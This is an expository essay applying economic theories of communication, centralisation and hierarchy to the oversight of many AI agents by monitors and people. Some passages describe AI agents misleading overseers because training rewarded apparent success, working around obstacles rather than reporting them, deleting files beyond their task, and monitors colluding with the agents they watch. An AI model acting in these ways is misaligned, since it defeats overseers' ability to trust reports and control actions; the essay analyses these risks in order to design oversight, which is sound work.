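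Their first theorem is that any procedure that always finds the best allocation must also reveal prices that support it. Suppose the messages establish that an allocation is best. Several valuations may be consistent with what each bidder has said, and the allocation must be best for every combination of them. For each bidder and each alternative, take the largest gain over the chosen allocation that these valuations allow, and charge the bidder that much extra for the alternative. No bidder then gains by switching. The extra charges for an alternative cannot add up to more than zero, since otherwise some combination of valuations would make it better than the chosen allocation. Anyone who has seen the messages can therefore work out the prices. But the prices may differ for each bidder and each bundle, so there may be as many prices as valuations.

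Suppose two teams share four reviewers with different skills. Either team can finish its audit with any three reviewers, but only with some pairs. Giving all four to one team completes one audit, which is always at least half of the best possible result. To complete both, someone has to divide the reviewers into two pairs so that each team gets a pair it can use. This is difficult because each team knows only which of the six possible pairs work for itself.

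Nisan and Segal proved that any procedure guaranteeing two bidders more than half of the best possible value needs, in the worst case, at least as many bits as there are ways to choose half of the items:

| Items | Minimum number of bits |
|---|---|
| 4 | 6 |
| 40 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 50 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 100 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ |

They calculated that an average typist would need 164 years for the 40-item case. AI agents are much faster. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transmit the bits for 50 items in three and a half hours, but it would need about 320 billion years for 100 items. Faster communication therefore only slightly raises the number of items a centre can handle.

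These results are for the worst case. The communication needed can also be exponential on average, though Nisan and Segal don't claim that the probability distributions in that proof are realistic. The problem is far easier when the items have a simpler structure. If the items are substitutes, one price per item is enough, and the bidders can find those prices with a moderate number of messages. If the items are identical, like the review hours, the communication needed to get within a given percentage of the best result grows only with the logarithm of their number.

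Diminishing returns alone don't make the exact problem easy, but they guarantee at least half of the best value if the centre hands out the items one at a time, each to the bidder who reports the largest added benefit. Ten teams sharing 50 reviewers would then have to send only 500 numbers. An overseer can therefore avoid most of the difficulty if it knows that reviewers are mostly interchangeable, but it does have to know that much about the work.

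### What the theorems take for granted

Of the five obstacles, these theorems mainly address collection. They measure how much information people must send even if the centre can calculate instantly. Nisan and Segal also considered computation, but thought communication was the tighter limit in practice because programs could already find the best allocation of hundreds of items once they had the bids.

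The theorems leave out tacit knowledge, because they assume that every trader knows what each bundle is worth and can say so. Segal mentions that even learning one's own valuations can take effort. For example, a team might have to try out a pair of reviewers to learn whether they can do an audit together. Albrecht raises the more basic objection that nobody could have described the iPhone to a planner before somebody had imagined it.

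Another assumption is that agents report honestly. In *Game Forms with Minimal Message Spaces*, Reichelstein and Reiter (1988) dropped it and studied how large the message space must be if each trader's message has to be the best response to everyone else's. With N traders and L goods, competitive outcomes require roughly N(L−1) + L/(N−1) numbers. For ten traders and 100 goods, dropping the honesty assumption raises the requirement from 990 numbers to about 1,001.

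In Nisan and Segal's setting, the centre can give bidders a reason to report truthfully by paying each one, after the allocation, the total benefit that the others report. Each bidder then gains when the total benefit to all bidders rises. Charging bidders fees to cover these payments multiplies the communication by at most the number of bidders plus one, so truthful reporting needn't require much more communication. Both results assume that participants care about what they receive, and an AI agent may not.

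Nisan and Segal assume a common measure, money, in which they add up everyone's benefits. Mount and Reiter don't need one, because an outcome can be efficient in their sense without anyone comparing one person's gain with another's. An overseer ranking alerts from different kinds of tasks needs something closer to Nisan and Segal's total, but their theorem doesn't show how to construct it.

### Checking work without following the search

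The announcer in Albrecht's example already knew the answer and only had to convince others. Finding an answer is usually harder. Segal illustrates this with one object and two bidders who each value it at 0, 1, 2 or 3. If both announce their valuations, they send four bits. They can halve this to two if the first bidder says only "low" (0 or 1) or "high" (2 or 3), and the second then decides who gets the object. After "low", the second bidder takes it unless he values it at 0. After "high", he takes it only if he values it at 3.

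Checking an answer can take much less communication than finding it, and never takes more, because the messages that led to the answer can also be used to check it. In the review-hours example, the overseer exchanged twelve numbers with the teams to find a division that anyone could confirm with three. Prices act as a short certificate, which is evidence that lets someone verify a result without repeating the work.

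Some results have no short certificate. In the example with four reviewers, anyone can prove that both audits are possible by naming a division that works and letting each team confirm its half, but proving that no division works may take as much communication as listing every pair. Similarly, a monitor overseeing agents can support an alert by pointing to the harmful action in a trajectory, but an assurance that nothing harmful happened has to cover every action.

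The clearest example of work that comes with a certificate is in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that it came without a human-readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

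Lean's users certified the proof the next day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which experts had already vetted. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted every step.

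Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a check in which an independent program verified all 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results on which the main theorems depend. The check did not require understanding the proof or following the months of work that had produced it. Rubinstein's written guide to the proof was still a 265-page draft that rested on 13 unproved assumptions. The reviewers had verified the proof long before anyone could explain it. They could oversee the work without local knowledge, even though no person could have checked the result by reading.

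The overseer still has to know what the agent was supposed to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and zero to any positive power is zero. Lean would reject a proof of that statement, but it would accept a correct proof of a true statement that differed from the intended one. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the main theorem of the paper. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed might have assumed so.

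Someone also has to trust the checker. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026), who created Lean, describes how developers responded to errors in Lean's core checking program by adding more checkers. One of these, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision, can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. The effort is worthwhile because one checker works for every theorem. It would be harder to justify for a single company's refund policy, and many tasks have no precise statement of success to check against.

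A certificate also covers only the result. An agent could delete a colleague's files while searching for a proof, and the finished proof could still be valid. The people checking Alpöge's proof guarded against a related risk by running their checkers on an exported copy that malicious code in the original files could not reach. When an agent acts on the outside world, the overseer needs a way to detect harmful actions as well as evidence that the result is right.

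### Single agents and pairs

A monitor can check agents for harmful actions one at a time fairly quickly. If it needs one second to read a trajectory, it can read those of 10,000 agents in under three hours, and the time grows in proportion to the number of agents. But some harm comes from a combination of harmless actions. Suppose one agent deletes the old backups because a new backup system starts tonight, and another postpones the new system because it has found a fault. Together these decisions leave the company without backups, but each is reasonable on its own, so a monitor that reads the two trajectories separately may pass both.

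Among n agents there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so 10,000 agents form 49,995,000 pairs. Doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the number of pairs. A single monitor would need about 579 days to check every pair at one second each. A company could run 579 monitors in parallel and finish in about a day, so the number of pairs alone doesn't make central oversight impossible. But there are about 167 billion groups of three, and one monitor would need more than 5,000 years to check them at the same rate.

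This is mainly a problem of computation, because the overseer collects each trajectory only once, however many comparisons follow. A centre has one advantage here, since separate monitors would have to exchange information before they could compare anything. Nisan and Segal's theorem concerns private valuations, so it doesn't apply directly, but the structure is similar. If any group of agents could cause a harm that examining smaller groups wouldn't reveal, an overseer of 50 agents would have to examine about 10¹⁵ groups. In practice, the overseer has to assume, as with the auctions, that most combinations don't matter.

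The company can make that true by limiting which agents can affect each other. Dividing 10,000 agents into 100 groups of 100, with no shared files or accounts between groups, leaves 495,000 pairs of agents that can affect each other, about 1% of the original number. The company then loses whatever the groups could have achieved by working together.

Another way is to record which files, accounts and machines each agent uses, and to compare only agents that share at least one. If every agent uses five of these and shares each with nine others, there are at most 225,000 pairs to compare. But the record has to include everything through which agents can interfere with each other, because two agents that share no file or account can still promise the same hotel's last room to different guests.

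## Can AI make local knowledge central? The Brynjolfsson–Hitzig model and its critics

The theorems on communication assume that every trader knows what each bundle of goods is worth and can report it. Much of what people know at work is harder to pass on. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what would change if AI could put such knowledge into a form that can be transmitted, and if a head office could process all of it. They conclude that both changes would move decisions towards the centre, within firms and perhaps in whole economies.

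According to INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026), the commentator Martin Sandbu made a more radical argument, that AI makes a socialist economy possible in this century. Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, a blog post replying to him, repeats the Austrian answer that the necessary information is dispersed, local and often tacit. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument is easier to assess because they set out a model that shows which assumptions the result depends on.

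### Who should own the café

The model builds on the property-rights theory of the firm, which Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed. The theory starts from the observation that contracts are incomplete. For example, a café chain cannot write a contract that covers everything a manager should do to learn the neighbourhood's tastes. Ownership matters because an owner can keep using an asset if negotiations break down. That gives the owner a larger share of the earnings, and so a stronger reason to put in effort beforehand.

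In the simplest version, from slides Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) presented under the same title, a manager deals with a headquarters. There are two assets, the café and the knowledge of local tastes, and each is worthless without the other. The two parties first settle who owns what, and then each chooses how much effort to invest. Finally, they split the earnings so that each gets what it could have earned alone plus half of what they gain by working together.

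Suppose that each unit of the manager's effort adds 10 to earnings if the manager and headquarters work together, or 6 if the manager runs the café alone. For headquarters, the figures are 16 and 12. Effort of x reduces a party's own payoff by x²/2. An owner then chooses effort equal to half the sum of its joint and solo figures, and a party that could earn nothing alone chooses effort equal to half its joint figure.

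| Ownership | Manager's effort | Headquarters' effort | Total earnings minus costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager owns the café and the knowledge | 8 | 8 | 144 |
| Headquarters owns the café, manager keeps the knowledge | 5 | 8 | 133.5 |
| Headquarters owns both | 5 | 14 | 163.5 |

If nobody can transfer the manager's knowledge, only the first two arrangements are possible, and the manager should own the café. Taking the café away would make the manager work less without making headquarters work more, since headquarters couldn't run it without the knowledge. If AI makes the knowledge transferable, the third arrangement becomes possible, and with these numbers it is the best. But if headquarters' effort were worth only 2 on its own instead of 12, headquarters' owning both assets would give a total of 141, and the manager should keep the café.

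The model leads to Hayek's conclusion for a different reason. Hayek wanted the man on the spot to decide because he knew more, an argument that would hold even if everyone worked equally hard. In the model, the man on the spot should own the café because ownership makes him work harder to learn about it.

### Coordinating a hundred cafés

The full model has two managers and a headquarters, and it adds a reason to centralise. Decisions at one café may affect the other, and a headquarters that controls both can coordinate them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig represent this gain by a multiplier, m (λ in the paper), on the value of a manager's effort when headquarters directs both cafés. A second number, α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the effort's value that a manager with a café can achieve without headquarters.

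The parties divide the earnings by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the three could join. A manager joins before headquarters in half of these orders, and then adds only what he can achieve alone. In a sixth of them he joins second, just after headquarters. In the remaining third he joins last, and ownership makes no difference. If headquarters owns both cafés, the manager's incentive from the orders that matter is therefore m/6. If he owns his own café, it is 1/6 + α/2. Multiplying both by six gives the condition for central ownership:

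m > 1 + 3α

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because headquarters' own incentive is always stronger when it owns the cafés. The condition also requires knowledge to be transferable. If each manager's knowledge stays with him, headquarters gains nothing from owning the other café when that café's manager is absent. The comparison then includes no coordination gain, so the managers should own the cafés.

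Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then extend the model to N managers and a headquarters that can process only K cafés. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better whenever:

m > (N/K) × [1 + α(N+1)/(N−1)]

For 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, m must exceed 1.2 if headquarters can process all of them, 2.4 if it can process 50, and 12 if it can process 10. If coordination doubles the value of a manager's effort (m = 2), headquarters must be able to process at least 61 cafés.

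The formula only compares headquarters owning all 100 cafés with owning none, but a headquarters that can process 61 cafés could own those and leave the other 39 to their managers. The formula also includes no gain from coordination for locally owned cafés unless all 100 managers join headquarters, although smaller groups can gain too in the model. These simplifications make the formula a poor guide to how many decisions should move to the centre. Its main implication, that a centre can usefully control more when it can process more, is still plausible.

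### How AI moves knowledge to the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways AI makes knowledge transferable. It digitises what people have written down. It extracts know-how that people use but can't explain, for example by learning from transcripts of skilled workers. And it finds patterns that no one knew, as in predicting the structure of proteins. Hayek's shipper knew about the half-empty cargo ship because he was there, but Walmart can now use sales records at a data centre in Arkansas to detect surplus stock before a local shopkeeper does.

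AI also raises K. The paper cites an estimate that people consciously process as little as 60 bits a second, while a language model in 2025 could take in a few hundred to a couple of thousand pages at once. Search tools let a model look up relevant facts in much larger collections.

Their best evidence predates modern AI. In the 1980s, the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to direct each shop on when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said that a manager's job was to execute the plan, not to make it. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central staff decided what each store would stock. These cases show that a head office can take over routine decisions when it receives the data quickly.

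The paper's statistics on market concentration are weaker evidence because they measure the size of firms, and a large firm can still leave decisions to its branches. For example, the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI.

### When decisions would stay local

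Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several conditions that would keep decisions local. Signals take time to travel, so a Mars rover has to steer itself, and a trading program next to the exchange can beat a distant one. Some knowledge comes from rare cases with few records, where systems trained on past data do worst. The law can also require local control, and people may simply want a human judge. Local decisions may also have an advantage in turbulent periods. But they expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, though they don't estimate how fast.

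In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, an official comment on the paper, Goldfarb objects that knowledge can also move from the center outward. Local franchise managers already follow a manual for much of their job, while the hard-to-copy skills in marketing and supply chains are at headquarters. If AI makes those skills transferable, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. Goldfarb also expects powerful AI to spread as widely as personal computers did, and he doubts that a model of a firm supports conclusions about Hayek and socialism.

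Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that the same logic can also favour decentralisation, but argue that the gains from coordination would still favour the centre where decisions depend heavily on each other. They add that a single AI agent has often outperformed a group of agents in recent studies. This evidence is a weak answer to Goldfarb because the studies concern how well AI systems solve a task, not who should control a restaurant. Whether AI centralises a particular business depends on whose knowledge was hard to copy before AI.

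### Whether the knowledge exists before the decision

Most of the other objections concern AI planning in general, not this model. Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, hold that computation cannot replace the discovery that takes place in a competitive market. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023), they say that anyone who assumes perfect knowledge and unchanging conditions has solved the calculation problem only by assumption. On this view, a planner cannot simply collect the data, because some of it will not exist until people have traded.

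The economist Lynne Kiesling gives the example of someone asked out of the blue what they would pay for a can of sparkling water. They probably have no answer until they have just walked five miles in the heat and see a can for $1.49. In Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, Kiesling adds that a machine can compare options only after people have told it what matters to them.

This is a good objection to a plan worked out entirely in advance, but it doesn't rule out central control. The owner of 100 cafés could sell the can at ten different prices and compare the results. Discovery requires trying things, which a centre can also do. Boettke, Candela and Truitt, in *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2024), reply that noticing a problem worth solving is a skill that nobody can fully put into words, and that fewer people exercise it when decisions move to the centre. They also argue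 that producers together will always use more knowledge than the planner, since producers may soon have computing power like the planner's.

"Always" is too strong. A hundred producers who consult the same AI model about the same data may notice the same opportunities and overlook the same ones. But the reply does point to a gap in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, where the supply of new ideas doesn't depend on how many people are free to act on them. The model leaves some room for discovery, because the manager can invest in learning local tastes, but that knowledge then becomes an asset that headquarters can take over.

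Brynjolfsson and Hitzig come closest to answering the objection, and concede part of it, when they say that contracts will stay incomplete even between machines. AI systems on the spot may therefore need the right to decide what to do when something unforeseen happens.

Fernández Salguero says his simulation of a planner and two markets did not yet give them the same discovery problem. He suggests an experiment in which planners and firms both search for new techniques, make irreversible investments, and learn from failure. Dapprich and Greenwood, in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, likewise reject the claim that a philosophical account of markets shows technology to be irrelevant.

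### More reasoning power and the limits of the record

Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, separates bounded rationality from the knowledge problem, which the model treats as parallel. Bounded rationality is the economist Herbert Simon's term for people's limited information, time and ability to think through their options. Davidson grants that AI helps with this when the options and data are known, but he denies that it solves the knowledge problem, because someone still has to put tacit knowledge into machine-readable form and AI can't reach knowledge that arises only in a particular situation. He also argues that AI is backward-looking because it learns from past data, while entrepreneurs look forward.

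Davidson's last argument has held up poorly. It relied on 2023 research suggesting that language models could not generalise beyond their training data. In November 2026 Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, so it had no earlier proof to learn from. But mathematics is a favourable case, because everything needed for a proof can be written down. A model with no information about a broken oven can't plan around it, however well it reasons. Davidson's point about collection therefore holds up better than his point about imagination.

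Davidson also explains why large companies can plan although countries have failed at it. Following the economist Murray Rothbard, he argues that a company can value goods it makes for its own use because outside markets price similar goods. When sales fell in 1924, General Motors discovered it lacked reliable figures on how many of its cars customers were buying. It had to set up dealer reports and buy data on new registrations from an outside firm. This dependence on outside markets limits what follows from Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, in which a headquarters can take over every café and still buy flour at a market price. If one headquarters owned the whole economy, it would again face von Mises's question about capital goods, which knowledge of local tastes would not answer.

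### A planner surrounded by other AI systems

The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* that an AI planner would have to predict what millions of other AI systems will do, because firms and individuals will use AI to make their own decisions. He argues that no single system will be far enough ahead of the others to do this. More computing power increases the planner's capacity, but it also makes the economy more complex.

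The conclusion depends on that premise, and Tabarrok gives no evidence for it. One company or government could have far more computing power than everyone else. The argument also applies only if the planner doesn't control the AI systems. A planner that controlled them could instruct them instead of predicting what they will do, although it would still have to deal with people who use AI to evade the plan.

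Brynjolfsson and Hitzig briefly acknowledge a similar point, that machines may multiply the situations a plan has to consider, so planners have to do more just to keep up. In their formula, the number of things to coordinate, N, would then rise along with K. If both double, the condition for central control barely changes. The outcome then depends on whether N or K grows faster, which neither they nor Tabarrok have measured.

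### Power as a reason to decentralise

Daron Acemoglu, writing for Project Syndicate in 2023, defends decentralisation on grounds of both knowledge and power. He agrees with Hayek that adapting to change requires creating information as well as processing it. But he adds that even an AI able to do all the market's calculations would give dangerous power to whoever controlled it. His example is the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Acemoglu argues that Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as possible, so the famine was not the result of a miscalculation.

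Acemoglu also doubts that markets will stay decentralised, because a few large companies lead AI development and much of humanity may get its information from the same model. He therefore suggests that regulation may be needed to keep information and power dispersed, which reverses the political lesson usually drawn from Hayek.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig largely agree about the danger. They warn that concentrated firms can lobby more effectively and control what people read, and that people may invest less in their own skills. In the café example, the manager's effort falls from 8 to 5 when headquarters owns everything, even though the total rises. They think the political outcome depends less on centralisation itself than on whether those in charge are accountable. Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, shares the concern and recommends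 strengthening the local foundations of political institutions. This argument holds even if the centre is efficient, so better AI does not weaken it.

### What is on record about an AI agent

An AI agent's knowledge is easier to centralise than a café manager's. The agent's instructions arrive as text, software can log its actions, and its output is usually digital. An overseer can copy this whole trajectory with almost no effort and without the agent's cooperation. The copy still lacks facts that never enter the trajectory, but far more of an agent's working knowledge is written down from the start than any manager's.

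Training gives an AI agent dispositions, such as a tendency to work around an obstacle instead of reporting it. These are stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig count knowledge in weights as codified because a company can store it centrally and copy it. That is enough for production, where a bank can use a model to detect fraud without understanding how it works. But an overseer needs to know what an agent will do in a situation nobody has tried, and can't learn this just by having the weights. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's economic model doesn't account for knowledge that, like these dispositions, is easy to transfer but hard to interpret.

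Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, calls the resulting problem "asymmetric understanding". AI agents can learn how people think, but people may be unable to translate an agent's decision rule into concepts they have. People then cannot verify the agent's aims from outside, so an agent with the wrong aims could go undetected. Brunnermeier says this holds even in principle, but no one has shown that it does. He is mainly concerned with human observers. An AI monitor might understand an agent better than a person could, though a monitor that resembles the agent may share its blind spots.

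The centre can run copies of an AI agent through thousands of test situations and record what they do, which it can't do with people. This partly makes up for not being able to read the agent's weights. Testing works least well for rare situations, and a serious failure may well occur in one of those. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also identify rare situations as a weakness of learning from data.

### Which objections apply to oversight

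The model's own argument for local ownership mostly disappears when the local party is an AI agent, because an agent doesn't work harder for a share of the earnings. If we set α to zero to reflect this, the condition becomes m > N/K, and a headquarters that doubles the value of effort needs to process 51 of 100 units instead of 61. But the people who deploy the agents still respond to incentives, and a team that hands all responsibility for its agents to a central office has less reason to learn how they behave.

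Boettke and Candela's point about prices doesn't apply to an overseer, who isn't looking for the most valuable use of steel, but their point about discovery does. Nobody can list every kind of harm before agents start work, and how serious an action is may become clear only in context, like the value of the sparkling water. But the centre has an advantage in discovering harms. If many agents are copies of one model, a fault that appears in one hospital is a warning about the others, and only someone who hears from several hospitals will connect the cases.

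Davidson's distinction between reasoning and knowledge applies almost unchanged to overseeing AI agents. A better monitor can judge a longer trajectory, but it can't detect that a deleted file was the only copy if nothing it receives contains that fact. His claim that machines are "simply not opportunistic" does not apply as well. He uses it to argue that delegating to AI should not create the conflict of interest that arises with human employees. If that were true, truthful reporting would not be an obstacle to overseeing agents. But an agent can mislead an overseer without any self-interest if training rewarded it for appearing to succeed.

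Tabarrok's premise is more plausible for oversight than for planning, because a company's monitors and agents often come from the same generation of models. Neither is much more capable than the other, and each improvement in the monitor may arrive with agents that do more and are harder to predict. The overseer does have an easier task than Tabarrok's planner in that it can read what an agent did without having predicted it. That helps when the company can undo the harm. When an action is irreversible, the overseer has to anticipate it or limit in advance what the agent can do.

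Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's formula also understates the capacity an overseer needs, because K counts units one at a time and omits pairs of agents that may interfere with each other.

Acemoglu's argument applies to AI oversight with the least change. An overseer that can read every trajectory can see what the agents' users are working on, and one that can stop any agent can stop those of a competitor or critic. Goldfarb's point suggests a way to reduce this concentration of power. A model's developer has much of the knowledge about how the model tends to fail. If the developer can build that knowledge into a monitor, a hospital, for example, could run the monitor itself without sending its records to anyone.

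## Layers of supervisors: from the firm to AI systems that check other AI systems

Many large firms work well under a central management that directs thousands of people, although nobody at the top knows what each employee is doing. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase explained that firms exist because giving orders inside a firm can cost less than arranging the same work through a market. As Williamson (1988) recounts in *The Logic of Economic Organization*, Coase thought a firm would stop growing when organising one more transaction inside it cost as much as carrying it out through the market.

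Firms work around the limits of any one manager by adding layers of supervision. A director might supervise ten managers, each of whom supervises ten team leaders, and so on. An overseer of thousands of AI agents can build the same structure out of people, automated monitors or both. Economists have studied what goes wrong in such structures since long before AI agents existed.

### Control loss in a tall hierarchy

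In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson argued that a firm's size is limited by what he called control loss. Each layer passes reports up and instructions down, and some of the content is lost or changed on the way. The director also has limited attention, so learning about a new division means knowing less about the old ones. Control loss therefore occurs even when everyone in the firm wants the same thing, and conflicting goals make it worse.

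van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), who quote the argument at length in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, repeat an illustration that Williamson took from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. Eighteen people in turn redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous person's drawing, and the last drawing was a recognisable cat.

Let α be the fraction of a supervisor's intention that a subordinate carries out. If α is the same at every layer, the fraction that survives k layers is:

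αᵏ

The number of layers depends on the span of control, the number of subordinates one supervisor oversees directly. With a span of s, reaching N agents takes log N / log s layers. The table shows the results for one person overseeing 10,000 agents when 90% of the intention survives each layer.

| Span of control | Layers below the top | Supervisors in between | Intention that reaches the agents |
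|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1,110 | 66% |
| 100 | 2 | 100 | 81% |

The wide hierarchy looks better, but its supervisors have only a tenth as much time for each subordinate, so α would probably be lower. The wide hierarchy is still better if more than 81% of the intention survives each of its two layers.

Control loss limits a firm's size because costs grow faster than output. With a span of 10 and an α of 0.9, another layer multiplies the workforce by 10 but the useful output by only 9. Suppose each worker costs $1 an hour, including a share of the managers' pay, and would bring in $2 an hour if control were perfect. Profit is then highest with six layers below the director, and a seventh would cause a loss.

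Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn argue that control eventually collapses in every organisation. In their simulation, a manager with poor information asks poor questions, gets poor answers and knows even less in the next round. Control collapsed within 100 rounds in eight of the ten runs they report. This result depends on their assumption that bad questions produce disproportionately bad answers. In an earlier version, the quality of the answers fell in proportion to the quality of the questions, and control varied without collapsing. They found this unrealistic and changed the assumption. They cite memory experiments in support, but the model is still weak evidence that collapse is inevitable.

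AI agents avoid one cause of control loss, because copying an agent's trajectory, the record of what it did, doesn't change it. The person at the top can open the record of any of the 10,000 agents without going through the layers, whereas a factory director cannot replay a worker's day. But nobody can read all the records, so most of what reaches the top will be summaries of summaries, which can seriously misrepresent what the agents did.

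Checking a few records at random is a partial remedy, though economists have disagreed about how much it helps in firms. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued in 1978 that control loss doesn't limit a firm's size if employees can't tell when someone is checking them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this argument because it depends on bold assumptions, and they cite a mathematical refutation from 1981. The argument also assumes that employees fear the consequences of being caught, which an AI agent may not.

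Random checks are useful even if they deter nobody, because they measure how common a fault is. If 1% of trajectories contain a fault, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether there are 10,000 agents or a million. If only one trajectory in 10,000 contains it, the chance is 3%.

### Passing only the exceptions up

The economist Luis Garicano published a different model of hierarchy in 2000, in which layers exist to reduce how much people have to learn. Workers learn to solve common problems. When they meet one they can't solve, they pass it to a specialist who has learned to solve rarer ones, and the specialist passes the hardest to the next level. This spares people at the bottom from learning to solve rare problems and keeps routine ones from taking up the time of people at the top.

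Suppose each worker meets one problem an hour and passes up a fraction q of them, and each question takes h hours of a supervisor's time. One supervisor can then serve this many workers:

1 / (h × q)

If workers pass up 10% of their problems and each problem takes a manager six minutes, the span is 100. If better communication cuts the six minutes to three, the span could double to 200. In Garicano's model, though, workers also learn less and ask more, because asking takes less time. If they now pass up 15%, the span is 133. Faster communication therefore widens spans and moves more problem-solving up the hierarchy.

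*Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a survey by Garicano and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, reports that the early evidence supports many of the theory's main implications. In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard use data on the earnings and organisation of American lawyers to estimate that working in hierarchies raises the lawyers' output by at least 30%. They get this estimate by fitting the model to the data, so it depends on the model being roughly right.

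The same arithmetic applies to monitors. Suppose 10,000 agents each finish one task an hour, a monitor escalates 1% of the tasks to people, and a person needs six minutes for each. That is ten hours of work every hour, so it takes ten people. If the monitor escalated only 0.1%, one person could do it, though actual escalation rates depend on the company and the work. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), the computer scientist Ian Foster similarly treats overseeing agents as a matter of allocating attention, whereas older software needed only commands.

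Garicano's model fits oversight least well in its assumption that workers know when they are stuck. A lawyer who can't answer a question knows to ask a partner, but an AI agent that has misunderstood its task may carry on without asking for help, and a monitor that doesn't recognise a harmful action won't escalate it. A low escalation rate can therefore mean either that the agents are doing well or that the monitor is missing problems, and the person at the top can't tell which from the rate alone.

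The best span also varies within a hierarchy. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* models an organisation that tries to keep both wages and delays down, and finds that spans should widen towards the bottom. The difference between levels shrinks as wages matter less, and disappears when only delays matter. AI monitors cost far less than managers, so on this model a hierarchy of them should have more even spans than a human one.

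### Supervisors who side with the supervised

In both models, people pass on what they know as well as they can. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a 1985 working paper that became a journal article in 1986, the economist Jean Tirole studied what happens when a supervisor and a worker can gain by hiding what they know.

The model has an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the worker's job is easy. The supervisor cannot forge this proof but can hide it by claiming to have found nothing. An owner who saw the proof would demand more work for the same pay, so the worker gains when the supervisor hides it and can share that gain with the supervisor.

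Suppose the supervisor's silence is worth $100 to the worker. The owner then has to offer the supervisor at least $100 for handing over proof, or the worker can outbid the owner. If secret deals are awkward enough that a $100 bribe is worth only $60 to the supervisor, a $60 reward is enough. The owner can also change the worker's contract so that less depends on the supervisor's report. Either way, the owner gains less from supervision than if the supervisor were honest. Tirole concluded that such coalitions between supervisors and workers can considerably reduce supervisory effort and communication within a hierarchy.

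Rewards for proof also make a supervisor's pay depend partly on luck, and a supervisor who dislikes risk will want extra pay to accept this. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) describes Tirole's best contract as a trade-off between discouraging collusion and insuring the supervisor.

AI agents don't usually have money for bribes, but a monitor could still side with an agent if, for example, training had rewarded both whenever a task finished without interruption. The counterpart of Tirole's remedy would be to reward the monitor during training for finding faults that people had planted. Unlike Tirole's supervisor, an AI monitor can raise an alert without proof, so rewarding every alert would produce many false ones. Requiring the monitor to cite an action in the trajectory for each alert would make it more like Tirole's supervisor.

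### Span of control for AI agents

In February 2026, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind applied several of these ideas to AI in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, which describes how agents could hand tasks to other agents and to people. The paper uses span of control in coordination to determine how many agents have to direct others, and in oversight to mean the number of agents a human expert can watch without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate.

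They write that the right span depends on the goal, the type of work, its complexity, and how much reliability matters compared with cost. They also expect delays and limited computing power to make a central AI coordinator a bottleneck, which is Hayek's objection to the planning board applied to software.

Delegation chains make monitoring harder. If agent A gives a task to agent B, and B gives part of it to agent C, A may have no contract with C and no access to C's work. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B monitor C and send A a signed report, for instance that C completed a subtask with a quality score of 0.87. A then checks how well B monitors C, perhaps relying on an outside body that has certified B's methods. The signature shows who wrote the report and that nobody has altered it since, which prevents Bartlett's kind of distortion, but the score itself may still be wrong.

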